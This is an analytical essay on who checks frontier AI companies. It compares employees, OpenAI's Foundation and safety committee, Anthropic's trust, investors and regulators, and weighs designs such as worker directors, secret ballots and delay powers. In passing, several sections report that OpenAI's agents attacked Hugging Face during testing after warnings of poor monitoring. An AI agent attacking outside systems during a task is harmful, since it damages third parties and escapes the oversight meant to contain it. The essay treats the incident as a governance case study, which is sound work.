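On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors will see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but the engagements are short and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. All three researchers called this a retreat from Altman's promise. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the assessors get far less access than an employee has, but welcomes the work as valuable and considers the assessors credible.

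If OpenAI's account is right, three people broke rules that apply to everyone and faced an ordinary consequence. If their own account is right, the company punished them without telling them the full charge, which would fail Bovens's requirement that people have a chance to explain themselves before they are judged. In either case, their employer could examine their conduct down to the settings on their phones, and nobody scrutinized the signers of 2023 in a similar way.

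### What this does to safety warnings

The asymmetry makes it safest for employees to say what most colleagues and the leader already think. An early warning usually goes against those views, because only a few specialists may be able to see a new danger, and the leader may not want to hear about it.

Suppose ten employees notice the same problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the dismissal of some colleagues cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only two people can see the problem, the same cut lowers that chance from 51% to about 10%. Directors may then take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

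According to the House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, two employees told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. No report suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees, but executives could easily set aside a warning from only two people.

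It is hard to know how much the dismissals have frightened other staff. Korbak says that former colleagues have told the three they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, but he is a party to the dispute. OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Before this case, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI. Vague grounds probably make the fear worse even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke cannot tell whether they are about to break it themselves.

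The arrangements with outside assessors may not reassure employees. The team from Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with a person who approaches it without OpenAI's pre-approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to contradict her managers in confidence would first have to let the company know that she is talking to the assessors.

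Employees in the minority can sometimes dissent safely, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have evidently tolerated a good deal of public complaint. Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's criticisms of the company and stayed in their jobs. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy to be allowed to say so. The legal and practical risk is greater when an employee gives outsiders the evidence behind a complaint, because that evidence is often confidential.

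### Reputation, the press and the courts

Accountability can also be informal. Grant and Keohane list peer judgement and damage to public reputation among the ways to hold the powerful to account. These work only if people know who acted, and a third of the Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 kept their names private. They had good reason to, but anonymity would protect a majority that had behaved badly as well as a vulnerable minority.

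Future employers are unlikely to penalize employees for a successful revolt. In 2023, other companies were recruiting OpenAI's staff during the revolt. By contrast, the three people dismissed in 2026 have to explain to employers why OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust, without knowing exactly what the accusation meant.

Courts can force people to explain themselves under oath. Sutskever and Mira Murati had to describe what they had known about Altman, but only because Musk had sued OpenAI. More than 700 other signers have never had to do the same. Even Sutskever and Murati were witnesses in a case about the company's conduct, not about whether they had been right to sign.

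Prosecutors and regulators also tend to pursue the company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI, and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Employees' testimony could fill those gaps and help hold OpenAI to account, but it would not make the employees accountable for their own use of power.

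### Does a resignation need an explanation?

Defenders of the staff can reply that employees don't have to answer to anyone. An employee who resigns only withdraws her own labour, and she doesn't have to justify this to shareholders any more than a customer has to justify changing shops. This seems right for one person leaving a job. It also covers Pachocki and his two colleagues, who simply left on the Friday night.

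It does not cover the letter, because the signers offered to stay if other people resigned from the board. They got most of what they wanted and stayed, so they withdrew no labour.

A trade union also sets conditions on its members' labour, and few people think a threatened strike over pay is illegitimate. But a pay claim concerns the strikers' own terms of work, and union leaders have to answer to the members who elected them. OpenAI's signers had no elected leaders, and they changed who controlled a charity whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. Anyone outside the company who thought the signers had made a mistake had no one to complain to.

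## Do boards, nonprofits, trusts and regulators make better checks?

Nobody can hold OpenAI's staff accountable for their 2023 revolt, but that counts against employee power only if someone else would be a better check on an AI company. The main candidates are its board, the nonprofit or trust that chooses the board, its investors and the state.

Six criteria help compare boards, nonprofits, trusts and regulators as checks. A check needs *information* about what the company is doing, early enough to act on it. It needs *independence from profit*, because people who would lose money by stopping a launch will be slow to do so. It has a *public mandate* if the people who bear the risk helped choose it. It should have a *duty to give reasons*, and someone should be able to *remove* it if it uses its power badly. It also needs the *power to enforce its decisions* when executives, staff or customers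 resist.

Some of these criteria conflict. Letting investors dismiss a guardian makes her easier to remove, but it also gives her a reason to protect their profits. Having to defend its reasons in court makes a regulator more accountable but probably slower.

An ordinary board has the legal power to make decisions, and shareholders can vote it out. But most shareholders want profit, so the directors they elect are poor judges of when a company should give it up. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic have each put another body above the board.

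### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI could not simply abolish its nonprofit, because it began as a charity and the attorneys general of Delaware and California regulate it. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it had to accept conditions from both attorneys general.

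The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

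The Foundation can veto major transactions too. Fried and Reiter read the new rules as requiring the company's directors to ignore investors' interests on questions of safety and security. That is stricter than Delaware's usual rule for public benefit corporations, under which directors must balance those interests against others.

Normally, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene if it disagrees. This gives it a formal veto over releases, which OpenAI's employees have never had. But the committee has to know when to use the veto, and most of what it knows about an unreleased model presumably comes from the company. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging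 Face, and it is not publicly known whether that warning reached the committee.

The Foundation is also not fully independent of the business. When Fried and Reiter wrote, it had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so nearly the same people sat on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

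Even directors who own no shares have a financial conflict, because the OpenAI Foundation owns shares. Its 26% stake was worth about $222 billion at OpenAI's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A delay that cut the valuation by a quarter would cost the Foundation about $55 billion that it could otherwise spend on causes such as medical research. A conscientious director might find that harder to accept than losing her own money.

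It is difficult to tell from outside what the committee did with its powers in 2026, including whether it quietly delayed several models or approved everything. Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI have to disclose little about their governance. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed addressed their October letter to the committee, among others, and no answer from it is publicly known.

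The conditions of 2025 may not be permanent either. One of the paper's authors told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI would still have to persuade both attorneys general, who are elected, and that is a stronger safeguard than Google's staff had when Google dropped its weapons pledge.

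### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has rules meant to prevent such a financial conflict by keeping its trustees from having a financial interest in the company. Its five seats are for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which also describes the rules. The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing, never expires, and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board (four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker).

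The trustees have less direct power than OpenAI's committee. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The prospectus also denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

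Suppose a model due for release in three weeks is dangerous. To stop the launch, the trustees have to learn of the danger, agree among themselves, and persuade or replace the directors they chose. The directors then have to vote against the launch, and the chief executive has to obey. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the trustees would stop the launch about one time in three. The steps are probably not independent, since an obvious danger would make all of them easier.

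A vacant seat can end the trust's majority on the board. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston recounts, so the majority lasted 38 days. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis of the charter by the pseudonymous writer loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees had the power to fill the seat, so they were partly responsible for the vacancy.

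When the trust had three members, Kingston thought their expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI systems. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, has since joined Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The blogger thezvi still considers the trust a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees can ask good questions without being engineers, but they may depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to answer them.

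Anthropic's trustees also have no public mandate. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The company's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### The founders' share, and who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders gained control of one "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports from the prospectus that selling more stock to the public cannot dilute this voting power. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders.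 The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders own much less of the company than they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million shares for each founder, about 1.7 billion in total, including some stock options and unvested shares. Lichtenberg equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders' combined stake is about 10%. They have pledged to give most of it away and would keep their votes. Four of the seven can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports, and if only three remained, two would be enough.

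The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders can now resist investors who want faster profits. But they include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, who also chairs the board, so the arrangement protects the managers from investors without providing a check on the managers.

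The trust is supposed to be that check, so it matters who can overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" in the original design that let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as AI became more powerful. An older charter, quoted by ailabwatch in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, allowed certain changes with 75% of the general votes, or with separate majorities of the founders and two groups of investors. By October 2026, loops could find no way in the charter for shareholders to override the trust. That power presumably lay in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

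The flotation appears to have changed who can use this power. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. The employees vote through special "Class E" shares. Outside investors hold at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they could not reach any supermajority of those votes without the founders. If the old 75% threshold applied to today's general votes, the founders would still need about half of the outside investors' votes to reach it.

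If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees have a narrow formal veto, because the founders need their consent to overrule the trustees. Employees cannot start that process alone, and those who have pledged the most stock to charity have the most votes. The trust could also block a leader only until the staff agreed to help him override it. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff were willing to give a popular leader that kind of help.

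### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call people like the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" and describe them as agents without principals. An agent normally acts for somebody who can replace her, as a director acts for shareholders, but the guardians act for humanity, which cannot replace them. It is also hard for a company to tie their pay to good results, because benefit to humanity, unlike profit, has no agreed measure.

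Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because guardians gain nothing from a fight and face pressure from investors, business partners, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can restrain them. The guardians exist to put the mission first, so harming investors is not in itself a failure. The arrangement fails when they harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

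The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to give the company a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever ran the company's operations and finances. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

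In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Some customers responded with a boycott, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor got involved. The directors and Unilever fought in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's itself was worth. The directors' attempt to end the sales led to a 2022 arrangement in which Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever separated itself from its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

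The second example is OpenAI's board. When its directors dismissed Altman, they risked wiping out the investors, and most of them lost their seats. They may also have made the company less safe, since prominent researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter believe Anthropic avoided this danger with what they call a kill switch, the investors' power to end the trust and remove the directors it chose. They expect other companies that install guardians to copy it, but concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

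### How much do two failures prove?

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians whose missions conflicted so sharply with investors' interests. Other companies with a social mission avoid the conflict. For example, Patagonia has no outside investors, and the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk largely wants what the company's investors want.

The record is short. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted 21 years before breaking down, and OpenAI's nonprofit had shared its business with investors for about four years before its breakdown, so there were two breakdowns in roughly 25 company-years. Even if the true risk were only 2% a year, there would be about a 9% chance of two or more breakdowns in that time. Fully insulated guardians are probably risky, but two cases are too few to estimate how risky. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work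 well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

The Ben & Jerry's case also has features that AI companies lack. Its directors controlled the mission while Unilever controlled the money, so each side could undermine the other, whereas the OpenAI Foundation chooses the whole board of the company below it. Unilever also had other troubles in those years, including a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business, so the boycott may not account for all of its losses. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the paper's disputes, which is a reason to want a second account, though his may still be right.

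OpenAI's breakdown is as much evidence about employees as about guardians. Dismissing a chief executive does not usually destroy a company, but it nearly destroyed OpenAI because almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whose later departures Fried and Reiter count as a loss for safety, both signed the staff letter. If the staff had stayed and worked under Emmett Shear, the directors' decision might now look like successful oversight.

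"Agents without principals" is also too strong a description of OpenAI's directors. The attorneys general cannot replace the directors as easily as shareholders replace a board, but they can enforce the charity's purpose in court, and in 2025 they used their position to obtain new conditions. Fried and Reiter define accountability to investors as the power to replace the guardians. Under Bovens's broader definition, an attorney general who demands an explanation and can go to court over the answer also counts as a forum that holds directors to account. Anthropic's trustees come closer to having no principal. The company's reported new arrangement gives them one, made up of the founders they are supposed to oversee and the staff those founders employ.

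The argument applies in part to employees. They too claim to act for humanity without its consent, and no attorney general supervises them. But unlike the trustees, they own shares and need their jobs, so harming the company also harms them. Most of them are therefore more likely to do too little than too much. If they do go too far, investors have no effective way to stop them, because dismissing 747 people would cause the damage the investors feared.

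Employees can also weaken their own influence by resigning. Some of Google's most determined objectors quit over its classified contract. Google kept the contract and had fewer employees left who would oppose the next one.

### What regulators can compel or stop

A regulator can bind every company in its territory at once. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little good, because rivals without guardians will rush to take the business the others give up. Employees face the same problem, as OpenAI showed when it signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's refusal took effect.

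The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a company's models, and tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall them. This amounts to a formal veto over which models stay on the European market, though the Commission would usually use it after a model's launch. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

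The Act's fines are small relative to Anthropic's revenue, and losing the European market would hurt the company far more. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures that thezvi collects. A fine in 2026 could therefore have reached about $138 million, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue that quarter.

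California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act does not let him forbid a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 also concerns transparency.

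California nearly had a stronger law. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The state has gone further through charity law and the courts. In 2025 its attorney general secured the safety committee's power to halt OpenAI's releases, though the committee decides whether to use it. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking penalties and an injunction. If a court grants the injunction, it could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which no published risk policy could do.

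No federal agency has a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model on safety grounds, though securities law required Anthropic to describe its unusual share structure before it sold stock to the public. Nor does the federal government always favor safety when it intervenes. Two of its most forceful interventions in 2026 had little to do with restraining dangerous AI. It punished Anthropic for being too cautious, labelling it a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. And by Nvidia's account, the government's input helped persuade the board to reinstate Jensen Huang that November.

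Companies also help shape the powers that regulators will have over them. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated would have let the government halt a company's training only briefly and only with a court's approval. OpenAI supported bills in Illinois and California, while its president helped fund a super PAC that opposes stricter rules. Companies can be sincere in supporting a bill, and they know things that legislators need to know. California's experience suggests that a law requiring disclosure is easier to pass than one that lets someone stop a launch.

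Regulators do best on mandate, reasons and removability. They work under laws that elected representatives passed, courts can make them justify their decisions, and voters can replace the politicians in charge. But their mandate ends at the border. A model built in San Francisco could harm someone in Kenya who has no vote in California, though she has no vote in OpenAI's Foundation or its workforce either.

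Their main weakness is a lack of information. They can test a chatbot once it is public, but before launch they depend on what the company gives them. California complains that OpenAI has given it very little.

### Investors

Investors lack the independence to act as a good check, and at Anthropic they also lack the votes. In its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, the company tells buyers of its public shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Buyers increasingly accept such terms. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors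 have had little financial reason to insist on control.

Some shareholders do raise public concerns. For years, activists used Meta's annual meetings to press the company about children's safety, and it resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. The activists had identified a real problem, but their votes were not enough to make Meta deal with it.

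### How the checks depend on one another

Employees can give regulators and guardians the inside information they most lack. An engineer who knows that a monitoring system was switched off can tell California's lawyers which messages to ask for, or tell the safety committee that a reassuring report was incomplete. In either case, someone with a mandate or a legal duty makes the decision, so the engineer does not have to claim a right to make it herself.

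Staff can also help enforce a promise. If OpenAI's committee halted a release and executives ignored the order, employees would probably be the first to notice. They could refuse to work on the launch until the company obeyed. Their refusal would be much easier to defend than the 2023 letter because it would support a decision by the body that had the right to make it.

But staff can also overturn a decision. Suppose the committee halts a model that would have added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, and most employees threaten to move to a rival unless the Foundation replaces the committee's members. The directors would face the same kind of choice the old board faced in 2023, with more money at stake.

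The committee's directors would have two advantages over the board that tried to replace Altman. First, that board needed the staff to keep working under someone else, but to hold back a model, the committee only needs nobody to release it. Second, although employees could force out individual directors, abolishing the committee's powers would mean changing an agreement with the attorneys general, who do not have to worry about OpenAI's staff resigning.

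Neither advantage would stop the employees from building a similar model at the rival. In 2023 Microsoft could offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff partly because no rule limited what they could build there. If a regulator halted work on that kind of model at every company in its territory, staff would gain nothing by moving to a domestic rival, and their threat to leave would lose much of its force. They could still go abroad, but that is a much bigger step than changing employers within San Francisco.

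The table compares the checks as they stood at the end of 2026. Employees are strongest on information and on ensuring that a decision holds, and regulators are often weak on both. Employees are weakest on having a mandate, giving reasons and being removable, which are all areas where regulators are strong.

| Check | Information | Independence from profit | Public mandate | Duty to give reasons | Removability | Power to make a decision stick |
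|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | Good, if executives are candid | Low | None | Limited, mainly to shareholders and courts | Shareholders can vote it out | Strong, unless key staff revolt |
| OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee | Depends largely on the company | Mixed, as the Foundation owns 26% | Indirect, through two elected attorneys general | To the attorneys general, but rarely in public | Difficult | Formal veto over releases, with little public record of its use |
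| Anthropic's trust | Depends largely on the company | High | None | Little | Trustees choose their successors, and founders with employees can reportedly overrule them | Indirect, through the choice of directors |
| Investors | Mostly what the company discloses | Very low | None | None | Nobody can remove them, though they can sell | Weak at Anthropic, stronger where shares carry ordinary votes |
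| Regulators | Often late and dependent on company reports | Fairly high, despite lobbying | Yes, within their borders | Yes, with review by courts | Voters can replace the politicians in charge | Strong where the law allows, but few can stop a launch |
| Employees | Early and detailed, but uneven | Low for those with large shareholdings | None | None | The company can dismiss a few, but hardly a majority | Strong when they are scarce, united and able to leave |

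## Could employee power be made answerable, and will it last?

Employees often see problems early, but the public did not choose them, they owe nobody an explanation, and no one can remove a majority of them. A formal role could address some of these gaps, because the law or charter that created it could also set rules for who votes, what they must disclose and who may overrule them. Some designs have decades of evidence behind them, while others are only proposals.

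### Seats on the board

Germany has the best-known system of codetermination. A supervisory board appoints a company's executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. As Jäger and Schoefer explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), workers elect a third of this board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it at larger ones, where the shareholders' side has a tie-breaking vote.

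Staff directors are more answerable than people who sign a letter. They win their seats in a secret ballot, can lose them at the next election, and have to take a position on each proposal after hearing the other directors' arguments.

Their seats do not give them a veto, though. On a nine-member board with three staff directors, the staff directors can block a proposal only if at least two of the other six join them. Even with half the seats, they need one vote from the other side, because the chair breaks ties. Most European laws give workers only 20% to 40% of the seats, according to research quoted by Conversable Economist (2022).

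*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses a 1994 change in German law to measure the effects of worker directors. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A last-minute political compromise abolished this rule for companies with up to 500 employees that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it for older ones. Similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore differ permanently in whether workers sat on their boards.

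The researchers compared companies founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. Those with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and the main estimates ruled out an effect above 4%. They also had, if anything, more capital, and they produced 2% to 8% more per worker. These findings do not support the prediction, made by critics of codetermination, that workers would use their seats to raise their own pay and so drive away investors.

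Studies elsewhere have mostly found similar results. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviewed the European evidence and found that codetermination had no effect, or a very small positive one, on workers and companies. Workers at companies with worker directors earn more, but Blandhol attributes this to the companies' size and high union membership. In France, *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that employee directors had no significant effect on performance and had limited access to board committees. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) studied a later French rule for companies with more than 1,000 employees. Jäger and Schoefer describe the paper's results as similar to Germany's.

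The most likely explanation is that the seats carry little power. Worker representatives report little influence outside immediate working conditions, according to a 2021 review by Jäger and colleagues. The review also suggests that European companies already consult their staff informally, so a formal seat adds less than it might in the United States.

This is evidence against the fear that staff directors would ruin a company, but it has little bearing on AI safety, because the studies measured wages, investment and productivity, not harm to the public. Fewer than 7% of the newer companies in the German comparison had reached 500 employees, so most were much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Volkswagen's employees held half the seats on its supervisory board when it sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

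Staff directors might still be useful as a source of information. In Finland, companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, which tends to produce consultation rather than shared control. Jäger and Schoefer report larger productivity gains there. A director who works on a company's models could tell the rest of the board when a reassuring presentation left something out, without needing a majority.

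American law makes German-style codetermination harder to copy. Jäger and colleagues write that the National Labor Relations Act has barred workers from cooperative participation in corporate governance since 1935. A company could probably get around this by issuing employees a class of shares that can elect a director. Anthropic already has employee shares that carry a few votes.

### A second chamber

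Ferreras wants to go further and take away the shareholders' casting vote. Under her proposal for AI companies, investors and employees would each elect a chamber. The chambers would choose top management together, and major strategic decisions would need a majority in both. Employees and investors would therefore each have a formal veto.

Ferreras set out the two-chamber company in her 2017 book, *Firms as Political Entities*. She later applied the idea to AI, partly in reply to Helen Toner, who after leaving OpenAI's board recommended regulation, industry standards, whistleblower protection and public pressure. Ferreras thinks these measures lack force because they leave investors in control of the company.

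A second chamber could block more dangerous models, but it could also block more safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors would approve a dangerous model 80% of the time and employees 50% of the time. If the two chambers judge independently, both would approve it 40% of the time. If they tend to agree, perhaps because employees own shares too, the figure could be as high as 50%, which is still much better than 80%. If investors would approve a safe model 95% of the time and employees 90%, independent chambers would both approve it only about 86% of the time.

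The rule's effect depends on which decisions need the consent of both chambers. If a launch needs it, either chamber can stop the launch. But if a launch is already scheduled and a delay needs it, either chamber can force the launch to go ahead. A rule meant to make a company more careful would therefore have to cover launches, large training runs and the removal of safeguards, but not decisions to wait.

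There is almost no evidence on how this would work. The closest example is Germany's coal, steel and mining industries, where companies with more than 1,000 employees must give workers full parity with shareholders on the board. One study cited by Jäger and colleagues found that parity raised wages in those industries by 6%. That is a larger effect than minority seats have had, but the study compared whole industries, which is a weaker method.

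The employees' chamber would also answer only to employees, who could vote out representatives that ignored them. If a representative approved a reckless launch because employees wanted the share price to rise, the public could not vote her out.

### A secret ballot with published reasons

A company could instead let its whole staff vote on a specific decision. Britain has long required trade unions to hold a secret ballot before a lawful strike, and German workers elect their directors in secret. An AI company could have an outside body run the vote so neither managers nor colleagues would know how anyone voted.

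A ballot can also offer more choices than a letter, which people can only sign or not sign. Suppose that, of 770 employees, 300 want their dismissed chief executive back at once, 350 want an inquiry first, and 120 accept the dismissal. If the only option is a letter supporting his immediate return, the 350 may sign it because they prefer that to his dismissal. The letter would then have 650 signatures, or 84% of the staff, although only 39% wanted him back at once.

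If the ballot is secret, nobody can ask a voter to justify her vote, so someone else would have to give reasons. Employees who wanted a ballot could elect a small committee to write the case for their proposal, publish the evidence and answer questions afterwards. The board would publish its reply before the vote. The outside body could also report the results separately for employees with large and small shareholdings, as long as each group was big enough to hide individual votes. If only the largest shareholders opposed a delay, that might suggest their financial interests had influenced their votes.

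Whoever writes the ballot question has a lot of influence over the answer, and a board with confidential evidence may be unable to publish its best argument. A ballot would show more accurately what the staff want, which may be useful advice to a board, but it would not make the staff representative of anyone else.

### A power to delay

A suspensive veto lets employees delay a decision and force a review, but someone else makes the final decision. Britain's House of Lords has this kind of power. It can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently.

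Hazardous industries give workers a faster way to stop dangerous work. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, US regulators required offshore operators to let anyone on a rig stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of punishment. Others have to comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger has passed, so one identifiable person answers for the decision to restart even though anyone can stop the work.

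US workplace law also gives employees a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. The regulation applies when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no time to get an inspector in and, where possible, has asked the employer to fix the problem.

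Neither rule fits AI very well. An oil worker can see gas escaping, and it endangers her and the people around her. An AI researcher may be interpreting an ambiguous test result, and most of the people at risk may live far away. The right to refuse dangerous work would not protect the researcher, because the work is not dangerous to her in particular.

An AI company would therefore need a slower procedure. For example, if 15% of its staff voted for a delay in a secret ballot, the company would suspend a launch for 30 days while outside experts examined the model and published their findings. The board would then decide, and a regulator could step in if it had the power. A similar idea has some political support. Constantin reports that the House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman in October 2026 asked OpenAI to keep an existing pause on its models until independent oversight was in place.

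Whether such delays are worth their cost depends on how often the alarm is genuine and how good the review is. Suppose a 30-day delay costs $200 million, a disaster would do $10 billion of damage, and the reviewers catch half of all real dangers. Reviewing a genuine alarm prevents an expected $5 billion of damage (0.5 × $10 billion), so the delays pay for themselves if at least one alarm in 25 is genuine. If the company restricts what the reviewers can see and they catch only a tenth of real dangers, at least one alarm in five has to be genuine. A power to delay therefore needs reviewers with much better access than OpenAI has given its outside assessors so far.

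Employees could abuse the power by using it against every launch. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that October say 394 of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. Many signatories presumably want AI development in general to slow down, and could meet a low threshold for using the power whenever they liked. Allowing only one suspension for each model would help. The power would also need to cover testing and internal use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch that staff could have delayed.

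### Protected disclosure

Whistleblower law requires the least of employees, because they only report what they know and someone else decides what to do about it. The most developed American example is California's AI transparency law, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code for staff at companies that develop the most capable models.

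These companies may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, and they may not punish her for it. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If she sues and wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, according to CalMatters.

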